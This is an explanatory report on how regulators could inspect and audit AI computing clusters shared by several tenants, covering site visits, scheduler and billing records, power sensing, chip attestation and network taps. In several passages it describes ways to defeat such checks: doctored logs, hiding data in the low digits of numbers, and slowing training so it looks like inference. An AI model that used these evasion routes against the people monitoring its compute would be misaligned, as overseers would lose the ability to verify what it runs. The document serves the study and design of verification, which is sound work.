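# Inspecting and auditing AI computing clusters shared by several tenants

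## Shared AI clusters and what an inspection has to establish

A shared AI cluster is a large group of chips, joined by a fast network, on which several organisations run AI work. The chips are accelerators, processors built for AI computation, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia makes for data centres. The network lets thousands of them work on one job. A job, or workload, may be training a new model or using a finished one to answer users' requests, which is called inference. Buildings, power and chips on this scale can cost billions of dollars, so many AI developers rent them. A tenant is an organisation that runs its own work on part of a shared cluster. The operator runs the cluster day to day and assigns its chips.

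Governments have begun to set rules for the largest AI systems, and these rules need some form of verification. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. In a shared cluster, no single party can attest to everything. The owner of the building does not know what the chips compute, the operator does not normally read its tenants' code, and a tenant knows only its own part. An inspection, meaning a check by people with a right of access to the site, its equipment, records or staff, would have to combine these partial views. Few shared clusters have yet been inspected under AI rules, so the case for any particular method rests mostly on proposals, calculation, and analogy with audits in cloud computing and finance and with nuclear, chemical and environmental inspection.

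### From the building to the scheduler

A cluster first needs electricity and cooling. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI data centres, estimates in its running estimate *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* that each of the eight buildings at this Texas site has about 103 megawatts for its computers, or 824 megawatts once all eight are running. Chillers, a gas-fired power plant and a one-gigawatt substation stand beside the buildings.

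Isambard-AI, a publicly funded machine in Bristol, is far smaller. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* describes it as something like four large shipping containers fixed together, with no offices and a closed loop of coolant running through the computing hardware. It has 5,448 Nvidia "superchips", each of which combines a GPU with an ordinary processor. Each server, or node, contains four superchips, and a high-speed network links the 1,362 nodes.

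A program called the scheduler decides which job gets which chips and when. Isambard-AI uses one called Slurm, described in *Job scheduling*, the guide by the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), which runs the machine. A user submits a job with a request for resources, and Slurm rejects it if it would take that user above 512 jobs waiting or running. Otherwise the job queues until nodes are free, runs for at most 24 hours, and releases the nodes. BriCS charges the project in node-hours. Work that needs longer than a day has to save its state and resume in a new job, so a month-long training run can appear in the records as thirty or more separate jobs, and an inspector has to link them to identify the run.

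Tenants that rent whole blocks of servers usually run their own scheduler inside the block. The operator's records may then show only which customer rented the chips, how many, and for how many hours. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, call that quantity a compute budget. The customer can use it for one large training run, several small ones or inference.

### Who owns, who runs and who sees

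At least five companies have roles at the Abilene site. Lancium only finds the land and provides the power infrastructure, according to Robb (2025), in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*, and Crusoe builds the facility. According to a press report that Siegler quotes, Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own the site, and Oracle has a 15-year lease. Oracle buys the chips and leases the computing power to OpenAI, which serves its own customers. Baxtel, a directory of data centres, calls the site the Lancium campus, so these accounts do not settle who owns the land itself. An inspector would need to see the deeds and leases to know whose permission is required to enter each part of the site.

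| Party | At Abilene | What it can see | What it normally cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner or site developer | Lancium (land and power) | Construction, the site's total power draw | Which chips are inside, who uses them |
| Owner of the building | Crusoe and Blue Owl Capital | Power and cooling by building, people and equipment coming in | What the chips compute |
| Chip owner and operator | Oracle | Number and type of chips, customer's identity and bill, power use, network traffic volumes | The tenant's code and data |
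| Tenant | OpenAI | Its own code, data, models and customer accounts | Other tenants' work, most of the operator's own systems |
| Tenant's customer | Users of OpenAI's models | Its own requests and the answers | Which chips, or even which site, produced them |

The operator's row has the best evidence; the other rows are inferences from what each party handles. Heim's team interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and read the privacy policies of large and small ones. Providers already held customers' names, payment details and internet addresses. They also had records of what hardware each customer rented and for how many hours, and of their clusters' power use and network traffic. Some also recorded how busy each chip was. They did not collect code, training data or training settings, and had generally built their services so that they could not. Heim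 and colleagues found that a customer can fake much of the identity data but can hardly alter the billing data, so an inspector can rely more on the billing data.

Sometimes the chip owner and operator is also a competitor of its tenant. SpaceX merged with the AI developer xAI in February 2026. According to its share prospectus, quoted in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026), xAI's model Grok 5 is training at the Colossus II data centre while Anthropic, a rival developer, rents capacity "across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II". Either side can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, added in a statement Willison also quotes that the company may reclaim the computing power if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Willison remarks that Musk would presumably be the judge of that. An operator in that position holds records about a competitor and can evict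 it, so its word about that tenant, favourable or not, is weaker evidence than the word of an operator with no models of its own. The short notice period also means that a list of tenants can be out of date within a quarter.

### Four forms of sharing

The coarsest way to divide a facility is to lease out a hall, a building or a whole site. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic took the entire capacity of Colossus 1 in May 2026, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. OpenAI's buildings at Abilene are another example. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* lists Microsoft as the owner of the chips in the buildings now under construction next door. Walls separate the users in this arrangement, so a right to enter OpenAI's buildings would not by itself let an inspector into Microsoft's.

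With reserved servers, a tenant has sole use of particular machines for months or years in a building that others also use. Google's deal with SpaceX suggests how such a contract can work. According to Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute*, Google rents roughly 110,000 GPUs from October 2026, and could leave or take fewer at a lower fee if SpaceX had not delivered the agreed number by 30 September. An outsider cannot tell from a number of chips where they are. Nor can an outsider tell from the prospectus whether Anthropic and xAI have separate halls at Colossus II or neighbouring servers on one network, which determines whether an inspector has to check physical access to a hall or the configuration of a network.

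Time-sharing goes further, because the same node on Isambard-AI can serve a cardiology project in the morning and a language model in the afternoon. An inspector can therefore establish who was using a chip only for a given hour, by checking the scheduler's log. Time-sharing also brings many more tenants. Scientific Computing World's *Isambard-AI marks first year with 1,000 research projects and major AI breakthroughs* counts more than 4,000 users. Most are small. The largest award in *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, the British government's guide to its public machines, was 150,000 GPU-hours over six months, equivalent to about 34 chips running continuously. Isambard-AI also gives dedicated access to start-ups backed by the government's Sovereign AI fund, so one network can have both forms of sharing.

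Some accelerators can run several users' jobs at once, each on a slice of the chip. BriCS's *Resource Management Model* says GPUs will be shared "where possible" for work that is not compute-intensive. A developer that trains large models has little reason to rent a fraction of a chip, so slicing matters mainly for small users. The boundary between users on the same chip lies in its circuits and control software, where a visiting inspector cannot see it.

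### Five claims to check

An inspector of a shared cluster may have to check that the declared chips are there, that the tenants are who they say they are, that the workloads are as declared, that isolation between tenants holds, and that the parties meet their safety and security duties. The questions about chips, workloads and duties would also arise at a site with a single user. They correspond roughly to the scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written for agreements between states. The scheme splits verification into showing that declared computing complies with the rules and showing that no large undeclared computing exists. Identity and isolation become separate questions because the cluster has more than one user.

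Even for one of the most closely watched sites in the world, the public figure for chips rests on a chain of inferences. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene will have about 1,019,000 "H100-equivalents" when complete (the H100 is an older Nvidia chip used as a yardstick). It bases this on satellite and drone images, a model of the cooling equipment, regulatory filings and company statements. Oracle told investors on 10 September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, and Epoch AI assumes that "delivered" means the chips are installed and ready. It dates the last two buildings to about 1 November, assuming they take as long as an earlier one did. Inspectors inside the site could replace most of these inferences with a count, but they could not show that the owner has no chips elsewhere. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task.

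The name on a contract is only a first step in identifying a tenant. Heim and colleagues point to the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky customers, which looks for the beneficial owner, the party that ultimately controls the customer. They also warn that a developer could split its work among several providers, in which case each provider's customer list would be accurate but none would show all of the developer's work. On a research machine, more parties are involved in vouching for users. Users of Isambard-AI log in with the identities their home institutions give them (Williams and Alam, 2024, *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity*). Only a project's lead researcher may invite people, and BriCS allows that person to invite anyone within the parameters of the role. The government's science department allocates most of the machine's time and the university allocates 5% (Williams,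 2025, *The Isambards*), so the operator does not choose the projects. An inspector who wanted to know why a certain user was on the machine might need answers from the department, the university and the project lead. Commercial tenants can also have customers of their own. Google, for example, rents SpaceX's chips to serve the business customers of its Gemini Enterprise product. A rule has to specify how far down that chain the duty to identify people extends.

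To check that workloads are as declared, inspectors have to establish what kind of job ran and how much computing it used. The evidence for both ranges from billing records to repeating part of the computation. The operator's records help most with the amount, because the number of chips multiplied by the hours of use gives an upper limit on the computing any single job could have used, even if nobody knows what the job was.

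Isolation keeps one tenant from reading or disturbing another's work. The operator is normally responsible for it, and tenants care about it because their models and data are worth stealing. It also matters to inspectors because if tenant B can run jobs on servers booked to tenant A, the records of who used what are wrong, and the checks on identity and workloads become unreliable. The inspection can itself breach isolation if the inspector passes one tenant's secrets to a rival.

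The provider and the tenant have different safety and security duties, so an inspector has to know who is responsible for each one. In the usual arrangement described by Heim and colleagues, the provider is responsible for locks, guards, cameras, firmware updates, hardware disposal and network protection, and the tenant is responsible for its own data, staff training and access rules. They judged in 2024 that good practice on both sides would probably stop most opportunistic attackers but would almost certainly fail against state-backed ones. An inspector therefore can't judge whether a cluster is secure until a standard specifies which attackers it must withstand. Many safety duties, such as testing a model before release, fall on the tenant alone, and the provider may have no evidence about them.

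### A hypothetical cluster

The calculations in later sections use a hypothetical facility with 100,000 accelerators under a single operator. Tenant A uses 60,000, tenant B 25,000 and tenant C 10,000, all on reserved servers, and a pool of small users time-shares the remaining 5,000. No real site has exactly this make-up, but the total is close to the number Google rents from SpaceX, and the pool is nearly as large as Isambard-AI.

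Tenants A and B together hold 85% of the chips, so checking two organisations would cover most of the hardware. The pool holds only 5% but could contain a thousand projects if it resembled Isambard-AI. Shares also depend on which total is used, since 1,000 unexplained chips are 1% of the cluster but 10% of tenant C's chips.

### Inspection, audit, monitoring and model testing

Suppose tenant B has declared that it uses its 25,000 chips only for inference. An inspector could visit for a day, count the servers, read the operator's records and question the engineers. This would give strong evidence about that day but weaker evidence about the weeks before and after. An audit is a structured review of evidence against a stated standard, ending in a written opinion. The auditor would test whether the records for a whole year support B's declaration, and might never touch a server. Continuous monitoring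 uses instruments or software, such as meters on the power supply, to record the cluster's activity between visits. It covers every hour, provided nobody has tampered with the instruments. Heim and colleagues suggest matching the method to the risk, with spot checks for less risky activities and continuous monitoring for riskier ones.

Testing a model is different from inspecting the cluster it runs on. Testers give the model tasks and study its answers, for example to find out whether it would help somebody build a weapon, and they can do so without knowing where it runs. An inspector can supply evidence the testers lack that the model they examined is the one on B's chips. For this reason, Baker and colleagues' scheme separates verifying that models and outputs were produced as claimed from verifying the test results. They add that a rule such as a cap on the computing used in training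 may fail to reduce the danger that prompted it, even if compliance is perfectly verified, and that finding this out takes a separate analysis.

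## What a site visit can show, and how a computing facility differs from a physical plant

A visit to a shared cluster would start from a declaration. Before the inspectors arrive, the operator of the hypothetical 100,000-chip cluster gives them a list of serial numbers and rack positions, drawings of the building, a network plan, the site's power rating and a table of which tenant has which servers. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains that verification usually begins this way because a declaration contains a limited number of concrete claims, and inspectors only have to find one that does not match what they see.

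Inspectors of a computing cluster could work in the same order as chemical inspectors. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) tour plants that produce toxic chemicals, draw up a detailed plan, inspect the equipment and then review the records. The steps in the table come largely from proposals for treaties between states. How well each step supports the five claims in a cluster with several tenants is inferred from what the step lets an inspector see.

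| Step | Claims it supports well | Claims it supports in part |
|---|---|---|
| Match the inventory to racks and serial numbers | Chips | Tenants' identity |
| Search for undeclared rooms | Chips | Safety and security duties |
| Trace the cabling | None | Workloads, isolation |
| Check seals and cameras | Chips | Isolation, safety and security duties |
| Compare power capacity with the declared chips | None | Chips, workloads |
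| Interview staff | None | All five |

### Racks and rooms

Inspectors pick racks, read the chips' serial numbers and compare them with the list. Checking all 100,000 chips at one a minute would take one person almost 1,700 hours, so inspectors would take a sample. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose checking a random sample of the declared chips and judge that such checks could begin within a year.

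When a cluster has several tenants, inspectors also look up each server's serial number in the operator's table of tenants. If a server in tenant B's rows is listed under tenant A, either the table or the server's location is wrong. A match links the server to a customer account but does not identify the people behind it.

A serial number identifies a chip's package but is little evidence of what circuits are inside. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image a chip's tens of billions of transistors without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical. This matters most between rival states, which might build hidden functions into hardware. An ordinary cheater would more likely swap labels. Nvidia's H100 contains a cryptographic key that could identify the chip electronically, but it is still uncertain how well such keys resist extraction. A cheaper idea in the same report is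 to stick glitter on the hardware and photograph it. The random pattern is hard to reproduce, and the next inspector can compare it with the photograph.

To look for undeclared rooms, inspectors compare the building with its drawings, ask for locked doors to be opened, and follow any power feed or coolant pipe that leads to an area left blank on the plan. They can also check the locks and guards, which are among the provider's security duties. Inspectors can use well-tested methods from nuclear arms control to confirm that a building matches its design. In a shared building, the difficulty is more likely to be legal, because a locked door may lead to a hall that inspectors have no right to enter and therefore cannot check.

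### Cables, seals and cameras

The cabling determines which servers can work together on one job and whether tenant A's servers have a path to tenant B's. If each tenant has its own switches and cables, inspectors can trace them in a morning and get good evidence that the tenants were isolated on that day. If the tenants share switches, their separation depends on the switches' settings, and the inspectors have to read the configuration with an engineer.

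It is much harder to show that no other connection leaves the building. Harack and colleagues point out that the operator would have to show that no device inside could transmit a signal out, and that nobody could bring in a new one unnoticed. Transmitters and the drones that might carry them in keep getting smaller.

Seals and cameras help inspectors check whether the findings of one visit still hold in the weeks after it. A seal shows the next inspector whether someone has opened a server, though it cannot prevent them from doing so. Wasil and colleagues describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts seals with unique identifiers on nuclear material and examines them on each visit. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that AI hardware should also be required to show evidence of tampering, because absolute protection against tampering is the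 wrong requirement.

Data centres already have security cameras. Scher and Thiergart propose pointing some of them at the chips to catch anyone who adds or removes a server or changes its connections. They expect international inspectors to prefer installing their own cameras. Infrared cameras, microphones and vibration sensors could add coverage without picking up what the chips compute.

Maintenance complicates this. Suppose each server holds eight chips and technicians open one server in a hundred every month. They would then break 125 seals a month in the hypothetical cluster, and somebody would have to match each broken seal with a repair ticket, a discarded part and camera footage. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to return when the operator wants to replace or update equipment, which is a heavy commitment at a site this size.

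Inspectors can also monitor what enters and leaves a site. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a post from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, begins with this case. The method suited missiles because they are too big to leave any other way. At a data centre, it would detect racks of chips going in or out, but not a trained model sent out over a network cable. Scher and Thiergart think joint monitoring of data-centre gates could be ready in less than two years.

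### Power capacity

The site's electrical equipment limits the number of chips it can run. The figures for Colossus 1 imply roughly 1.4 kilowatts per GPU. At that ratio, the hypothetical cluster needs about 140 megawatts. If the inspectors find transformers and cooling for 200 megawatts, the site could support some 43,000 more chips, and the operator has to explain the difference. A thousand hidden chips would need only 1.4 megawatts, which could fit within any ordinary safety margin. The ratio also varies by chip type, so inspectors need the power ratings of the models actually installed.

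Checking a site's power supply works better from inside. Wasil and colleagues list building a data centre inside a power plant as a way to evade monitoring of the electricity grid. At a site with its own generators, such as Abilene, a visitor can read the rating plates on the generators as well as those at the substation.

Power, like chip-hours, sets an upper limit on the amount of computing but is poor evidence of what kind of computing it is. Ansari notes that climate simulation and molecular dynamics draw power in much the same way as AI training, and that no published study gives the false-alarm rate for detecting training from power data alone.

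### Interviews

Interviews with staff can reveal what an inspection of the equipment cannot, such as who asked for an extra link between two halls last month or why a row of servers has been off since Tuesday. Scher and Thiergart consider interviews available now and recommend holding them in neutral places, with guarantees of the interviewees' safety. They expect interviews and protected whistleblowing to be critical if states need verification soon.

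Harack and colleagues are more doubtful about interviews. They argue that an interview helps only if the person knows about a violation and wants to reveal it, and that the inspected party can give sensitive work to loyal staff or keep those who know out of the room. They are considering states that hide something central to their security, and they accept that when less is at stake, interviews across an organisation could give an inspector fairly high certainty. A regulator visiting a commercial cluster is usually closer to the lower-stakes case. The regulator can also question the guards, the operator's network engineers and the tenants' own technicians, who may all work for separate companies and would have to agree on any false account.

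The people who know most about a tenant's work may never come to the site. Wasil and colleagues treat inspecting AI developers as a separate activity, with its own interviews, code review and questions about safety culture. To find out whether tenant B tested its model before release, an inspector would do better to visit B's offices.

### Nuclear material and chip-hours

Nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium and plutonium. The amount that entered a plant, minus the amount that left, should equal the amount there now, and a gap means that some may be missing. The material has to be somewhere, and handling it leaves physical traces.

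A similar calculation for a cluster uses chip-hours. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the operator registers what its chips have done and tries to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Tenant B's 25,000 chips supply 18 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month. If B can account for 95% of them, the remaining 900,000 are equivalent to 1,250 chips working all month. Inspectors can search for a missing kilogram of plutonium because it still exists, but a used chip-hour leaves behind at most a record or a result.

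A chip can switch from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model without being moved, and an inspector standing in front of it would probably notice no change. Harack and colleagues call computation "universal and fungible", meaning that any suitable chip can do the job and nobody can tell from the result alone which one did. A chemical plant that changes its product, by contrast, normally needs different ingredients and leaves residues in its pipes.

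A trained model is also harder to track than a physical product because it is a file. A tenant can send a copy abroad and keep the original, so nothing at the site is missing. Even inspectors who could see all the data passing through the cables might overlook information hidden in the last digits of apparently random numbers. The people who chose the workloads may be on another continent, so inspectors touring the site may meet only guards and technicians.

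### Dual use and the pace of change

Andersson Sundén and colleagues consider dual use a harder problem for AI than for chemical weapons. Sarin, a nerve gas, has no civilian use, while the same GPUs can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. AI inspectors would therefore have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas chemical inspectors can check whether a substance is present.

Scher and Thiergart's example overstates the contrast. Phosgene was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactors could enrich it further for bombs. In both cases, though, inspectors can measure something, such as a quantity or a level of enrichment, while no instrument measures how dangerous a workload is. Rule-makers can use a measurable substitute, most often the amount of computing used in training. Scher and Thiergart do this themselves,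 but they warn that it is unlikely to remain good enough, partly because better methods will let developers train dangerous models with less computing. This problem affects the checks on workloads and safety duties, but not the counting of chips.

The Uppsala post also notes that the inspection procedures of the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention largely still hold in 2026, because chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed. AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures. Reading a serial number should work much the same way in five years, but the list of chips to check will be different, and the cluster size that matters may be too. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training, which spreads one job over several sites, to make groups of about 5,000 chips useful parts of a large training run. The whole pool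 of small users in the hypothetical cluster is that size, and an inspector might otherwise have left it for last.

### Proving absence

An operator can show that it has a certain rack by opening the door, but showing that it has no others requires a search of every place where one could be. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof, and it affects most of what an inspector wants to know about a shared cluster. For example, isolation is a claim that no path exists between two tenants, and a declaration that B only runs inference is a claim that B has done no training.

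Inspectors can partly work around the problem by starting from declarations and looking elsewhere for omissions. The supply of chips is also finite, so the more computing work inspectors can account for, the less capacity is left for hidden work. How well these methods work depends on how much there is to search. A patient team can enter every room in a building, but a search for chips at other sites has no such limit. The connections between tenants are limited in number, though changing one setting can open a new one after the team has left.

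### What digital records make easier

A cluster's scheduler can log every job on every chip, and the operator can make later changes to the log detectable. Few physical plants can match this. The operator calculates a short cryptographic fingerprint from the log, called a commitment, and gives it to inspectors while keeping the log itself. If inspectors later ask for the log, they can repeat the calculation, and one altered line would give a different fingerprint.

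The inspectors can do this remotely. The operator can make a cryptographic commitment to a large body of records, then reveal only a small part that the inspectors choose. Harack and colleagues argue that cryptographic claims, which the internet already depends on, can be at least as reliable in practice as physical ones.

However, a fingerprint only fixes what the operator wrote in the log, which may have been false from the start. Wasil and colleagues list doctored logs among the ways to defeat a data-centre inspection. Network equipment that both sides have examined could instead produce the fingerprints as the data pass through. The traffic among neighbouring AI chips is probably too heavy for that, so Harack and colleagues would put the equipment at the boundaries of groups of chips or of the whole site. Someone still has to visit to check that the equipment is on the right cable and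 that nobody has altered it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would similarly use continuous monitoring as the main source of evidence and send inspectors when the data look odd, when a state asks, or routinely at the most important facilities.

### Where physical access can replace missing technology

Scher and Thiergart accept that many of the best technical methods do not exist yet, but argue that more access, including physical inspection, can often take their place. Their strongest example is locating chips. The technical method would have each chip exchange signals with servers around the world and work out its position from the delays, but in November 2024 they judged that chips secure enough for this were at least two years away. Inspectors with a register, a sample of serial numbers and some cameras could do the same job much sooner, if the owners let them in. The argument holds for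 checking that the declared chips are present. Harack and colleagues agree that a facility can prove what equipment it contains, although Aaron Scher contributed to both reports, so their support is not fully independent. They add that inspectors could not frequently examine every chip in the world.

The argument mostly fails for workloads, for reasons that Scher and Thiergart give themselves. A developer could slow its training by 20% to make it look like inference to outside sensors. To prevent this, an inspector could read the tenant's code while measuring the chips' power draw, and use the result as a baseline for later readings. Another option is to repeat part of the work in a data centre that all parties trust. Both need far more than physical access, because the tenant has to show its code or somebody has to build the trusted data centre. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre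 computation as unverifiable if states adopted them today, and verifiable after five years of serious effort. In April 2026, Ansari classed meters built into the chips as still needing research and development, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for that work and a further four years for wide deployment.

One exception would suit tenant B. When many chips train a model together, they constantly exchange large updates, whereas a chip answering questions in text sends out very little. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and deliberately slow links between them. B's 25,000 chips would make about 196 pods. Inspectors could check the network equipment and leave cameras on it without seeing B's code. But the slow links might be too slow for images or video, and a new training method might need less communication.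 The operator of a shared cluster has another reason to object, because it could not rent those servers to a customer who wanted to train a large model until it had changed the network and the inspectors had returned.

Identifying the tenants, by contrast, requires no new technology. The evidence is in contracts and company registers, and a visit adds little beyond the names on locked cages and the entries in the visitors' book. For checking whether tenants are isolated from one another, site access is a good substitute for missing technology where walls and separate cables keep them apart. It is a poor substitute where the boundary is a switch setting or a partition inside a chip.

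Inspectors checking safety and security duties can see whether the doors lock, the guards check badges and old hardware is shredded. A walk through the site won't show whether a skilled attacker could get in over the network, so a site could pass every physical check and still fall short of its security standard.

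## Finding out what the chips have been computing

Counting tenant B's 25,000 chips does not show what they have been computing. An inspector needs special tools to find that out, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, points out. The table lists five kinds of evidence that can help, roughly in order of how much each one reveals about a tenant's work.

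| Evidence | What it records | Who could falsify it | What it reveals | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and scheduler records | Customer, chips, hours, job names | Operator; tenant for job names | Upper limit on each tenant's computing | In daily use |
| Power and other sensors | Electricity, temperature, chip activity | Whoever controls the sensor or the code it measures | Level of activity, hints about its kind | Meters in use, interpretation experimental |
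| Attestation | Signed state of hardware and software | Chip maker, or anyone who obtains its keys | Which model and code ran on that chip | Hardware on sale, few model services offer it |
| Network taps | Fingerprints of data crossing a cable | Whoever controls the tap, unless both sides check it | Whether records produced later match the traffic | Parts on sale, pilots still to come |
| Re-execution | Inputs, outputs and settings of a job | Tenant, by recording false settings | Whether the declared job gives the recorded result | Shown on a small model |

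### Billing and scheduler records

The operator keeps these records for its own purposes, so an inspector can ask for them on the first day. Ansari rates them deployable now, although they cover only one provider's chips.

Billing records are most useful for ruling out large training runs. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, roughly 40% of an H100's rated peak, reaching that threshold would take about 7 million chip-hours. The largest award on Britain's public machines, 150,000 GPU-hours, is about 2% of that. Inspectors could therefore clear most small users from the billing records alone, provided nobody has split a big project among many accounts. The same calculation cannot clear tenant B, whose 25,000 chips could pass the threshold in under 12 days.

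An inspector can check the hours billed by comparing the operator's invoices with tenant B's accounts. B would not want to pay for hours it did not use, and the operator would not want to give hours away, so both would usually have to cooperate to falsify the total. This comparison is much weaker evidence when the operator and tenant belong to the same company, as SpaceX and xAI do. Job names in the scheduler are weak evidence in any cluster, because users choose them.

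Where operators record how busy each chip is, software can use the measurements to guess the type of job. Ansari cites classifiers, trained on data from an MIT computing cluster, that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody had systematically tested them against tenants that disguise their work, and their accuracy falls when a job runs across several providers. Even with honest tenants, inspectors would have about ten errors a day to sort out if software classified B's chips once a day in 196 groups of 128 and got one reading in twenty wrong.

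### Power and other sensors

Electricity meter readings do not depend on the operator's bookkeeping, but a meter on the incoming supply measures only the combined power use of all the tenants. If B used 1,250 of its chips for undeclared training, they would draw about 1.75 of the site's 140 megawatts. Inspectors would need meters on each tenant's rows or on individual servers to notice that.

Training may be recognisable from the rhythm of its power draw. Chips that train a model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results, and their power draw rises and falls with this cycle. When chips answer requests, their power draw follows customer demand instead. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines whether a meter outside the chips could detect the training rhythm when an operator is trying to conceal it. The study simulates one dominant job, either training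 or inference, over a background of smaller training jobs. It had no real data, so all its power readings come from a mathematical model, and its results will apply to a working site only as far as the model resembles one.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured real hardware, using equipment from the engineering firm Amodo Design to record the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip during training, inference and work unrelated to AI. Some recordings contain episodes of training hidden inside declared inference, which is what an inspector would worry about with tenant B. The label on the published data gives a sampling rate of 10 megahertz, or ten million readings a second, far more than an ordinary electricity meter takes. Extending this method from one chip to 25,000 would require many sensors, and somebody would have to install and guard them all.

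Using the chips' own counters would be cheaper, since the H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and data transfers. Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against someone determined to cheat, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. A separate power sensor avoids that problem, but the tenant still controls the code that produces the power pattern.

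Baker and colleagues suggest a less ambitious use for sensors, which is to support compute accounting. Inspectors would check whether the declared jobs add up to the measured total, without having to recognise training from its pattern. This requires a good estimate of how efficiently each declared job ran, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

### Attestation

With attestation, the chip produces the evidence. In Nvidia's version, as Ansari describes it, the factory fuses a secret key into each GPU. The GPU starts only if its firmware has a valid signature, and then signs a report on its state. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the server's ordinary processor that even the operator cannot read, verifies the report. Cloud providers already use this technology to protect tenants from one another and from the provider. In a shared cluster, B could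 therefore give inspectors evidence without asking the operator to vouch for it.

*KNOX* (2026), a design for running AI models under regulatory supervision, takes a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, once per run. It then takes a fingerprint of each input with its output, and signs both fingerprints together with the GPU's own report. A verifier can conclude that a particular model gave a particular answer to a particular request on that hardware. If B had registered its models in advance, an inspector could compare fingerprints without receiving the models.

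This proves that an attested job took place, but B could have run other jobs on chips where attestation was off. A rule to prevent that would have to require attestation on every chip and an explanation for every gap.

The evidence is also reliable only if nobody can extract the secrets stored in the chip. Ansari points to the repeated security failures of SGX, an older Intel technology of the same kind, as a warning. Inspectors have to trust the manufacturer as well, which a national regulator might accept for a commercial cluster but a rival state probably would not.

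*Beyond Training* (2026) rates attested inference as near-term, estimating that providers could comply with a requirement for it within two or three years. The hardware is already in production, but Google's and Amazon's model services did not offer attested inference, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented it. Ansari is more cautious and says attestation on AI chips needs further research before regulators can rely on it. One reason he gives, citing earlier work, is that the protection did not yet extend to jobs running on several GPUs. That limit would rule out attesting large training runs, and it would affect B too, since a large model needs several chips even to answer one question.

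### Network taps

A tap copies the data on a cable. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) compares what an inspector can learn from tapping different cables. The links to the outside world carry customers' requests, the answers and administrators' commands, so they reveal the most about a job's purpose. The storage network carries datasets and models as the chips load and save them. The compute network carries the intermediate numbers that chips exchange during a calculation. An inspector can use these numbers to identify an individual computation, but there are far too many to store.

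Cankaya estimates the cost of tapping the outside links, starting with 256 GPUs answering requests. At speeds reported by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, they would produce about 385,000 tokens, or fragments of words, per second. Each token takes up about 250 bytes with its formatting, so the group would send 0.77 gigabits a second, and a site with 200,000 GPUs would send about 600 gigabits a second. Cankaya then allows for a hundred times as much traffic and prices the parts at $885,000, which is just under 0.01% of the roughly $9.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 1.

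Cankaya estimates that tapping the internal networks would cost roughly 0.2 to 1.5% as much as the data centre itself, depending on which links inspectors choose. At a site as expensive as Colossus 1, that is about $19 million to $140 million. These are all desk estimates. The figure for the outside links includes only the cost of parts, not the guards, the data storage or the computers that would later examine the data. It also assumes that the traffic is mostly text, and Cankaya lists the real mix of traffic at AI data centres as an open question.

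Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, is a good precedent for the hardware. It has used 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, partly because financial rules require such records. But an exchange can run its own taps, while the two sides of an AI inspection may distrust each other's equipment. The operator may fear that a tap will leak secrets, and the inspector may fear that the operator has rigged it.

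*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway that addresses both fears. The gateway rewrites the parts of each message where somebody could hide extra data, calculates a fingerprint of the contents, and sends only the fingerprints to the inspectors. A glass splitter in the outgoing cable gives a copy of everything sent to the operator, who can repeat the calculation and confirm that only fingerprints have left. Both sides need to inspect the splitter, but neither has to trust the other's processors. The gateway is still a design, and its inventors expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

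The gateway is meant to make it infeasible to get an undeclared job's results out unnoticed, though it would not stop the job from running. It can do this only if the building has no other connection to the outside. Taps on the internal links can also miss activity. Google links more than 9,000 of its own AI chips into a single pod, and Cankaya warns that taps placed only between such pods could miss an entire frontier training run. Many chips within a rack communicate over copper cables, which are harder to tap than glass fibre, and he expects suitable equipment to take at least a year to reach manufacturing.

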